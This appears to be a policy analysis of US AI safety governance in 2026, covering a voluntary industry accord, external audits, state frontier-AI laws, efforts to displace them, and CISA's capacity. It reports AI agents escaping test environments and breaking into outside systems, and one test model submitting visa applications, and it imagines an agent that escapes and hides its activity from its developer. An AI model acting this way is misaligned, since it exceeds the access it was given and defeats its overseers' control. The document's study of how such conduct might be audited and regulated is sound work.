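The accord's layers of checks resemble an arrangement that banks have long used. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the clause on hacking follows incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that leading developers already had such guardrails before the accord, although these didn't always work. The outside audit and the board committee are probably the most useful additions, because the first two layers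 depend on the same companies that missed the warning signs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but officials had announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Gold and Talcott reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The signatories allowed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

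The White House had a political reason to act before the November midterm elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken nine days before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

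| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an internal safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap for technical controls, with dates | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The White House's list of participants has SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of it.

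The order of these dates is slightly odd, because an auditor who starts on 31 December may have no agreed standards to audit against for another month. The board committee could also meet before the auditor has tested anything, and its first review would then mostly cover plans. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline.

The auditor's job has also changed slightly, though the difference may just be loose drafting. In September the auditor was to assess whether the company's controls worked. In December a White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, described the internal team and the auditor as being there "to monitor model safety". If an outside firm does the monitoring itself, it becomes one of the controls, and somebody else has to check its work.

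A company that misses a deadline under the accord breaks no law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". Officials could criticise the company publicly or remind it of the export controls they used in June. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had hired an auditor could face a claim for deception, but one that admitted to being late would be fairly safe.

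### What an auditor would need to see

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's largest gap is that it does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The criticism is right, although Desai's company sells this kind of audit and would presumably benefit from stricter qualifications.

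Suppose the auditor's task is to find out whether a developer can keep its agents offline during hacking tests. An auditor who read the written policy and interviewed two managers could easily conclude that the controls were good. To find the kind of failure OpenAI had, the auditor would need:

- the actual settings of the test network, and permission to try to get out of it;
- unreleased models, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack;
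- the records of test runs, including what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another;
- past security alerts and staff warnings, with what managers did about them.

The last item might have been the most useful at OpenAI. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. An auditor who had read those emails would have known which concerns to investigate.

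Random checks of the records would rarely be enough. Only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed involved a break-in. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and would have had to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance. Auditors will therefore need software that can search every run, and they should probably not rely entirely on the developer's software.

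Few firms can do all this work. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from professional auditors, who know how to examine evidence and management, and neither group is necessarily qualified to do the other's job. Deutscher mentions a standard for AI audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025. Desai describes a newer offering that combines this standard with SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, and repeats the technical tests every quarter. That would help a hospital choose an AI booking agent, but it is less clear whether it would cover a secret model in a developer's own test environment.

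Under the accord, the company chooses its auditor and presumably pays for the audit. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law provides some protection. At an American listed company, independent directors must hire the auditor and oversee its work, and a federally supervised board inspects the audit firms. The accord has independent directors receive the auditor's reports, but they do not necessarily choose the auditor. Letting them choose it would be an easy improvement, because an auditor is less likely to soften a finding if the managers it criticises can't fire it.

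Desai would also have auditors disclose their business ties to the developer, and would closely scrutinize any firm that helped design the controls it is reviewing.

Customers and the public might never see the audit results. The reports go to the board, and the roadmap is the only document on December's list that the companies agreed to announce. Some secrecy makes sense, because a full report on how an agent could escape would be useful to attackers. But a two-page summary of what the auditor examined, what it left out and what serious problems it found would help them very little. Without one, a hospital could know that its supplier had been audited but not whether the audit covered anything relevant.

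### What three states require

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The article describes Illinois's SB 315 as a similar law. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

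| | September accord | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Six signatories | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train; the heaviest duties start above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers |
| **What they must publish** | A roadmap for controls | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework | Similar to the other two states |
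| **How fast they must report incidents** | No deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Similar duty to report |
| **Outside audit** | Yes, with no date for finishing | Not required | Not required | Every year, starting in 2028 |
| **Penalties** | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, more for later ones | Civil penalties |
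| **Start** | First dates on 31 December 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |

The most important part of California's law is the safety framework, in which a large developer must explain how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. Because the developer writes the framework itself, it can make modest promises, but it must keep them, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

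California law may provide a way to enforce the federal accord. If a signatory copied the control standards it owes by 31 January into its California framework, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow them. That is small for any of the six companies, and only 0.2% of yearly revenue even for the smallest developer that has to publish a framework. The publicity and the evidence uncovered in a lawsuit might matter more, so a careful company may keep its federal promises out of its state documents.

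California law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. It might have helped the OpenAI staff in the New York Times account if they had been willing to go outside the company.

The duty to report incidents is much narrower than it sounds. California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
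- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack fell short of that threshold. New York's legislators later brought their law close to California's, so New York's shorter deadline probably applies to much the same incidents.

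### One incident under both systems

Suppose one of the six signatories tests an unreleased agent on 1 March 2027. The agent escapes its test environment, breaks into a hospital group's booking system and copies 40,000 patients' details. The hospitals cancel a day of appointments, but nobody is physically hurt. On 5 March, the developer's staff realise what has happened.

Under the accord, the internal team should fix the controls, the auditor should assess them at some point, and the board committee should receive a report. The developer did not promise in the accord to tell the hospitals, and it has no deadline for telling anyone else.

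The AI task force tried to fill part of this gap in October by telling developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Most developers would probably comply, if only to stay on good terms with the White House. But no statute clearly lets the task force punish a developer that doesn't tell it about the hospitals.

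State law might not help either. Nobody stole the model's weights, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the loss of control injured nobody. The fourth category might apply if the agent hid its activity from its developer. But the developer could reply that it was running a hacking test or that the episode shows no catastrophic risk, and that dispute could last much longer than 15 days.

If one of the cancelled appointments had been an urgent operation and the patient had suffered a serious injury, the developer would arguably have lost control of a model and caused bodily injury. It would then have to report to New York by 8 March and to California by 20 March, or to California within 24 hours if it knew of an imminent danger to other patients. The reports go to state officials, and California exempts them from its public records law. The frontier laws still do not guarantee that the hospitals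 hear from the developer.

In either version, California could sue if the developer had promised in its framework to keep agents offline and had not done so. From 2028, Illinois's annual audit might also uncover the faulty test environment before the next escape, but auditors would have to examine testing inside the company, where all the difficulties described above apply.

The hospitals could also sue. Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack are suing OpenAI under a California law on computer access, and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic told potential investors that its products could expose it to "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits may deter carelessness better than a $1 million fine, but they take years, and a hospital must first discover the break-in.

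Both systems therefore leave out the most common incident so far, in which an agent breaks into somebody's computers without hurting anyone. A short, separate requirement to warn the victim would fix this, and neither an audit nor a catastrophe threshold is a good substitute.

### The effort to displace state law

The Trump administration first tried to halt state AI regulation through Congress, pushing in July 2025 for a moratorium in its main budget bill, as the law firm Goodwin recounts. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

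In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws and made some federal funding conditional on a state having no "onerous" AI laws, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. O'Brien and Miller reported that officials were to list laws for the attorney general to challenge, and that states with those laws could lose broadband money.

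An executive order can't cancel a state law. Only federal law can do that, which normally means an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The Justice Department therefore needs to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or violates the Constitution, and it has two main constitutional arguments against the frontier laws:

- **Interstate commerce.** The department could argue that one state is regulating a national market. The Supreme Court made this harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from farms in other states.
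- **Free speech.** The department could argue that a state is forcing companies to speak. This might work against a duty to publish opinions about catastrophic risk, but looks weaker against a confidential report that an agent has injured someone.

The threat to funding is also limited, because Congress usually sets the conditions on federal grants and officials can't freely add their own. The sums evidently didn't deter New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, or Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 seven months after the order.

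In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to replace state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard". This is one of seven aims that Goodwin lists in its summary of the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, along with protecting children. The framework favours existing regulators and industry-led standards, and encourages Congress to help national security agencies understand the risks of frontier models. Its recommendations are not binding and, as Goodwin describes them, include no federal equivalent of state requirements that companies publish frameworks and report incidents.

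Goodwin judged in the spring that the administration's efforts had had limited impact on the states, which had enacted dozens of AI laws and introduced hundreds more. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that a court has blocked any of the three frontier laws.

Duball described Congress in September as at an impasse. Speaker Johnson said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles proposed by an earlier House task force, and that consensus was "elusive". Members have several competing bills. Duball also writes that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, which seems to conflict with his request in March for a national standard. He may want a law that removes state rules without adding federal ones. That would reconcile the two positions, but legislators whose states have just passed such rules would find it much harder to support.

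### One national rule or several

A developer trains one model and offers it in every state, so it can't easily build a separate version for Illinois. In practice, the strictest state sets the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Incidents may also involve military secrets or foreign spies, which a state emergency office is poorly equipped to handle. If 20 states collected reports on how agents escape, someone could steal the reports from any of 20 places. Paperwork during an emergency should also be kept to a minimum so that the developer can focus on stopping the agent.

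These are good reasons to have one national rule eventually, but they are weaker objections to the three existing laws, which are fairly similar. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, whereas the usual warning about a "patchwork" concerns start-ups that can't afford lawyers in 50 states. A company that large can write one framework that satisfies the strictest state, and report incidents everywhere within 72 hours. The argument for a national rule would be stronger if states began to impose conflicting duties, such as different tests that a model had to pass before release.

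The case against displacing state law now is that there are no binding federal rules to replace it. The accord covers six companies, and any of them can leave. New developers, and existing ones such as Microsoft, have made no commitments under it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants "robust legal liability" and regulation. Whether or not that much is needed, repealing the state duties before federal ones are in place would leave a gap that a deadlocked Congress might take years to fill. Legislators would also lose evidence from the states' experiment, including whether Illinois's audits find anything.

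Congress could avoid the gap by displacing state duties only when an equivalent federal duty takes effect. SB 53 already allows California to let developers report incidents under a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If Congress instead displaced the three laws before March 2027, the developer in the hospital example would have no deadline under any frontier-AI law for reporting the incident, even if the patient had died.

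## Which agencies do the work and whether they have the capacity

Executive Order 14409 relies heavily on CISA to protect ordinary American networks, but CISA had lost about a third of its staff before President Trump signed the order. The newer bodies, Gold Eagle and the AI task force, have powerful leaders but apparently little money of their own.

### What the order asks for

In Section 2, the White House gave three sets of officials 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to strengthen the government's own defences. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified and military networks, and the Secretary of War each had to "prioritize" their systems by taking "appropriate and expeditious action". Neither had to publish anything or meet a measurable target, so almost any activity would satisfy the two paragraphs of Section 2 that cover them.

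CISA's tasks were more specific:

- issue directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' networks;
- start or expand federal programmes that improve AI-enabled defensive tools;
- help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

CISA issued its main patching directive eight days after the order. The third task, helping hospitals and utilities, is much harder because it takes staff. There is no public list of hospitals or utilities that have received a frontier model this way.

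### CISA's staff and budget

The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) has the newest official staffing figures. CISA's workforce fell 33% in eighteen months, from 3,395 employees at the end of September 2024 to 3,178 a year later and 2,285 at the end of March 2026. Most of the drop came after September 2025, probably because many people who took buyouts stayed on the payroll until then.

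CISA is now trying to hire people back. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised in late June to refill about 600 jobs, and by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). By late November about 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance, and CISA planned at least 600 more hires, according to *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026).

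If CISA added 600 people to its March total and nobody left, it would have about 2,885, still 15% below its 2024 level. Adding all 1,000 would bring it to about 3,285, close to the 2024 level, but Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would fund only 2,865 positions.

| Fiscal year | Trump's request for CISA | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None (budget predates his term) | $2.87 billion |
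| 2026 | $2.38 billion | $2.61 billion |
| 2027 | $2.49 billion | Temporary funding until 11 December 2026 |

Congress cut CISA's 2026 budget by about 9%, roughly half the cut Trump wanted, but did not pass the budget until 30 April 2026, seven months into the fiscal year. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reports that negotiators had agreed in January on money to fill "critical" posts. But a dispute over immigration enforcement held up funding for the whole Department of Homeland Security, so some of the delay in rehiring probably had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

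Figures for the proposed 2027 cut to CISA's budget vary widely. CyberScoop (2026) found $707 million in one budget document and $361 million in another. The Congressional Research Service puts the cut at $386million compared with 2025, and at $118 million compared with what Congress enacted for 2026. The last figure seems the fairest measure of what the agency would lose now, and critics who cite $700 million overstate the cut.

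### The reasons for the cuts and the evidence of harm

The administration has said that CISA strayed from its main job by working on election misinformation, and that some of its services duplicate others. Trump also has a personal grievance against the agency's first director, Chris Krebs. He fired Krebs in 2020 for affirming that the election had been secure, and signed a memorandum against him in April 2025.

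The complaint about CISA's work on misinformation can't justify cuts on this scale, because that work was only a small part of what the agency did. The argument about duplication is more serious. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that in late August 2026 CISA ended six types of free security assessment for infrastructure operators, calling them redundant. A large power company can easily buy an assessment elsewhere, but a small water utility often can't. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told McKay about utilities with a dozen employees, one of whom "does cybersecurity in his spare time".

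Lewis added that these utilities were already helpless two years ago, before the cuts. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so even 500 extra field staff would each have about 100 to look after. Rebuilding CISA would help, but it wouldn't by itself give small operators the support they need.

CISA and its parent department have also ended some partnerships. In March 2025, Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which let companies and officials discuss threats in private. Later that year, CISA stopped funding a threat-sharing centre for state and local governments. In September 2026, CISA was still setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Gold Eagle therefore opened before the government had replaced one of its main ways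 of talking to the companies it wanted to recruit.

Experienced people have left too, including David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware. In August, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to study the effects of the cuts. They concede in their letter that little is known about those effects (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Critics have good evidence that CISA offers less help than it did, but much less evidence that particular attacks succeeded as a result.

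CISA's current priorities are also hard to reconcile with its cuts. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, is putting operational teams and regional staff first (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Yet in August CISA ended the assessments that regional staff carried out. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told McKay that most or all of the remaining field support for infrastructure operators would face cuts under the 2027 request. In October the agency began a yearlong review of its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*), which would have been more useful before the cuts.

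### Vacancies and dismissals

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. Nick Andersen has won praise as acting director, but his legal time limit in the role was due to run out in November (Starks, 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*). Trump has since nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data analytics firm Palantir, and an acting official can generally stay on while a nomination is pending.

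LoSapio gave only general answers about rebuilding the agency at his hearing on 19 November, and denied that the Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021, according to *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026). Senators from both parties oppose him, so the post could stay vacant well into 2027.

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also left in November. Trump plans to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. Until the Senate confirms her, Jay Clayton is doing the job while also serving as Director of National Intelligence and leading the AI task force. A senior official told Sabin that the three roles overlap, which is true, but combining them weakens a check in the order. The NSA's director must consult Clayton on the threshold for covered frontier models, and Clayton now also heads the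 intelligence community, which includes the NSA.

The NSA has kept most of its staff but lost its top two leaders. In April 2025, Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, and officials removed his civilian deputy, Wendy Noble. The far-right activist Laura Loomer said she had urged the dismissals because the two were disloyal, and the administration gave no detailed public reason. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls this a politically motivated purge that could make it harder for the NSA to coordinate testing. The agency probably still has enough technical skill. The greater danger is that a director who could be fired without explanation may hesitate to give the White House an unwelcome assessment of a favoured company's model.

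### Why the Treasury leads the clearinghouse

The order gives no reason for putting the Treasury in charge of Gold Eagle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent may be part of the explanation. He had called bankers together over Mythos in April, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that he and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, worked behind the scenes for some oversight of AI. The Treasury also works closely with banks, which have large security teams and can afford to scan a lot of software.

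The Brennan Center suspects that the White House turned to the Treasury to fill a leadership vacuum. It objects that the department understands threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response to AI. The security executive Alex Stamos likewise preferred restaffing CISA. Treasury officials have no particular reason to know how to repair a water plant's control system, which has little in common with a payment network.

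A cabinet secretary with the President's confidence can reach a chief executive more easily than the acting head of a shrunken agency can, which might matter when a software maker ignores a serious report. But the Treasury can't make up for CISA's missing staff by taking the lead, because CISA sponsors VINCE, the platform that manages the cases.

### Model testers and new recruits

The Commerce Department manages the voluntary model reviews, which have covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi. The order suggests a smaller role for the department, with Commerce consulted only through NIST. CAISI, the department's testing centre, is small, though no current official count of its staff appears to exist. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024, far less than the budgets of the companies whose models it tests. CAISI has still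 completed dozens of evaluations, but it is unclear how thoroughly it can test each model as releases become more frequent.

Section 2(f) gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, until 1 August to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force. Officials launched that programme in December 2025 to recruit 1,000 technologists for two-year assignments, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that it had brought in ten people by early June.

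Recruiting for cyber jobs had begun only weeks earlier, so ten is a poor predictor of the final number. But each department does its own hiring, and the security clearances that delay CISA's recruits would probably delay these too. People on two-year assignments also can't fully replace staff who spent a decade getting to know a region's utilities.

### The AI task force

Trump announced the AI task force on 4 October 2026. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists its leaders as Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor. Accounts differ on their titles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the Vice President, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks as members.

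The task force answers to Trump and Wiles and has no budget or statutory authority, but its members have substantial power in their own jobs. Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments. When the task force makes a request, companies have to consider that one of its leaders can also demand documents.

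The members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles favor some oversight, while Sacks and Michael are among those who fear that rules would slow development or protect the biggest companies. Kupor told Curi that fixed rules could soon have unintended consequences, and suggested that the group might divide AI regulation among several agencies.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and asked the President's science advisers to report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the charter gives the task force 120 days to complete its own report, which would make it due in mid-February 2027.

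CISA has been absent from the AI task force's public work. Experts warned in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA may be contributing privately, but its absence already creates a risk of duplicated work. On 12 November, members discussed how to encourage operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CISA was meanwhile finishing a rule, mandated by a 2022 law, that will require many of the same operators to report serious attacks within 72 hours.

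### Who does what

As of early December 2026, the main responsibilities were roughly these:

| Job | Who does it | Overlap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on AI models | The NSA's director sets the threshold; Commerce manages reviews and can restrict exports | The NSA and CAISI both have testing roles | Nobody has clear authority to settle a dispute with a developer |
| Coordinating software flaws | The Treasury leads Gold Eagle; CISA sponsors VINCE, where CERT/CC handles cases | Several industry projects do similar work | Jailbreaks and other flaws in models' behaviour |
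| Defending federal networks | CISA for civilian agencies; the Pentagon for its own; the NSA and the Committee on National Security Systems for the most sensitive | Fairly little | CISA's missing staff |
| Helping a rural hospital | CISA offers advice; the health department leads on its sector; states may help | Several sources of warnings | Nobody has to help install a fix |

AI companies don't fit neatly into this table. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that proposes making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. Developers would then have one obvious place to ask for help protecting their models and data centres, but CISA would become responsible for another group of organisations before it has replaced the staff it lost.

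Suppose a rural hospital with one IT technician learns that its scan viewer contains a dangerous flaw. The warning might come from Gold Eagle, CISA, the health department or the viewer's maker, and the technician may well hear from all four. Under the order, CISA might also help the hospital get a frontier model. But this flaw is already known, and the technician needs help testing and installing the patch. An AI agent might eventually do some of that work, if the hospital can trust it with its machines. For now the hospital needs a person who can visit or at least answer the phone, and no federal agency is required to provide one.

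## Why the current policy is hard to establish

Executive Order 14409 is public, but developers can't tell from it whether officials expect to see a new frontier model before release. The remaining evidence is in a framework that officials won't publish, private letters to companies, and press reports citing unnamed sources, so an accurate account of every public document could still misstate the policy.

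### Sources of confusion

The most obvious cause is that some rules are unpublished. Trump's order classified the cyber benchmark but not the testing framework. However, it did not require officials to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted. The terms for joining Gold Eagle are just as unclear. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit suing to obtain the framework, also requested any terms that officials had given AI companies. Officials listed 30 records in reply, but none contains such terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Companies may be joining without written terms, or the terms may be in files that nobody searched.

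Orders and requests to a single company can leave even less of a trace. When the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June, it listed about 100 of them in an unpublished annex. This figure comes from *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (Chavez, 2026), a start-up investor's sworn statement for the same lawsuit. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request, without any public order, and announced the limit itself. If another developer had quietly agreed to a similar request, there might be no public record of it.

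Reports about drafts also stay online after the drafts have changed. The May draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a summary for universities, describes that review as voluntary, while Tech Jack Solutions calls it mandatory. Lennett's comparison of the draft and final texts supports EDUCAUSE. Someone who read only the Tech Jack Solutions account would think the administration had abandoned mandatory testing, when it had actually shortened a voluntary review.

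Officials also contradict one another. In August one official implied that the framework was unclassified, but in October the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It can be unclear whose view an unnamed official represents. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in June that Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together.

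Some apparent contradictions are easier to resolve. Axios reported on 3 August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework. The next day, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the same companies had not yet seen its details. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen an early draft but not the final text.

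On 29 September, Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), so a search for the old term may now miss new documents. The new term is also misleading, because AI researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. A reader who knows that meaning could easily think the September accord is only about future machines, when it also covers models people use today.

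### One question on four dates

Must a developer show a frontier model to the government before releasing it?

| Date in 2026 | Formal federal rule | Observed practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | No. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules, which had never required developers to hand over a model | OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntary testing agreements with CAISI |
| 3 June | No. Trump had signed the order the day before, and agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework | Five developers had agreements with CAISI |
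| 27 June | No general duty. Anthropic needed a licence to give most foreigners access to two models it had already released | OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and officials were clearing partners for early access |
| 5 December | No, under the order. Outsiders can't read the framework | The largest developers appear to take part |

The legal answer is the same on all four dates, so someone who checked only the law would have missed the change. State law doesn't alter the answer, because California's SB 53 requires a published report rather than a government test.

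CAISI's agreements came before the new order. The newest dated from 5 May, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), but on 3 June a reader could easily have thought they resulted from the order.

The answer for 27 June is the hardest to state correctly. A licence requirement is different from a duty to show officials a model. But a lawyer for another developer planning to launch a similar model that day would have had to say that the developer had no duty to show anyone the model, and that officials might cut off its foreign customers if it didn't. They could do so with little warning. The government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

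As of 5 December, even the formal requirements are less certain than they look. The order rules out using its testing section to create a licensing requirement, but outsiders can't check what a developer agrees to by joining the framework. The evidence of what developers do in practice is also getting old. Nolan reported in August that the companies at the White House briefing had agreed to the arrangement, and the last known message clearing partners dates from 17 September. Nothing public shows whether any developer has since released a covered frontier model without a review. The law probably doesn't require a review, but the leading closed-model developers seem to go through one anyway, and one that refused would probably be taking a serious commercial risk.

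### What the June order's deadlines produced

The tasks in the White House order were due on 2 July and 1 August, and officials could complete several of them without publishing anything.

| Due | Task | Public result | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Prioritise the defence of national security and Pentagon systems | None required | What officials changed |
| 2 July | CISA: issue directives, expand defensive programmes, and help hospitals, banks and utilities get tools | A patching directive on 10 June | Which operators have received a frontier model |
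| 2 July | Treasury: form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Gold Eagle, announced on 14 July | Whether it existed by 2 July, its terms for joining, and how many flaws it has helped fix |
| 2 July | White House budget office: look for grant money for AI flaw detection | None required | Whether officials looked and found nothing |
| 1 August | Office of Personnel Management: expand cyber hiring through the US Tech Force | Cyber recruiting, which had begun before the order | How much the order added |
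| 1 August | Benchmark models' cyber abilities and set the threshold for covered frontier models | A general description from an official | The tests, the threshold, and when officials finished them |
| 1 August | Design the voluntary framework | A statement that it was complete | Its full contents and who has joined |

Officials may have met the deadline without publishing the result. The Pentagon may have done a great deal to protect its networks and would have good reasons not to describe the work.

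The official whom Axios quoted on 3 August said that the framework was complete but did not mention the benchmark or the threshold, so the announcement does not establish whether either was finished. Yet officials had been clearing partners for access to "a covered model" since 25 June. Either the NSA had a working threshold five weeks early, or officials were calling models "covered" before they had one. The second possibility would matter to developers because the label would then have depended on judgement rather than a test score.

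The framework described as "complete" may still have been a draft. Forlini (2026) wrote in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies reviewed the "current draft" on 4 August. The version the government is withholding is dated 31 July, so the companies may have seen the finished text, and "draft" may have been the reporter's word. But if officials revised it after the companies reviewed it, the rules now in use could differ from every account published in August.

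### What public trackers record and miss

The Federal Register, the government's official journal, is the best place to check the wording of an executive order or formal regulation, but officials generally don't have to publish private letters, informal requests or voluntary agreements there. It printed the order on 5 June, three days after Trump signed it. Someone who relied on it in June would have found an invitation to voluntary testing, but not the letter that led Anthropic to take two models offline. Trump posted the September accord on his social media platform.

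AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, makes such documents easier to find, but its summaries need checking. On 10 June, AGORA's page on the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), had a machine-generated summary that mentioned the clearinghouse and the classified benchmark. The summary left out the voluntary framework and the disclaimer of mandatory licensing, the two parts a developer would most need to know about. AGORA warned that an editor had not yet reviewed the summary, and provided the full text underneath.

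Even a perfect summary of the order would have been a poor guide to what happened next. WICHE's *EO 14409 Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an entry in a policy tracker for higher education, describes a federal policy that generally supports AI innovation, which is a fair reading of the text. AGORA lists the order as enacted on 2 June, which was still correct on 27 June, although officials were by then treating developers very differently. To follow the change, a tracker would also have to record events, including those known only from a company's announcement or an unnamed source, and indicate how reliable each account is.

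### The practical costs

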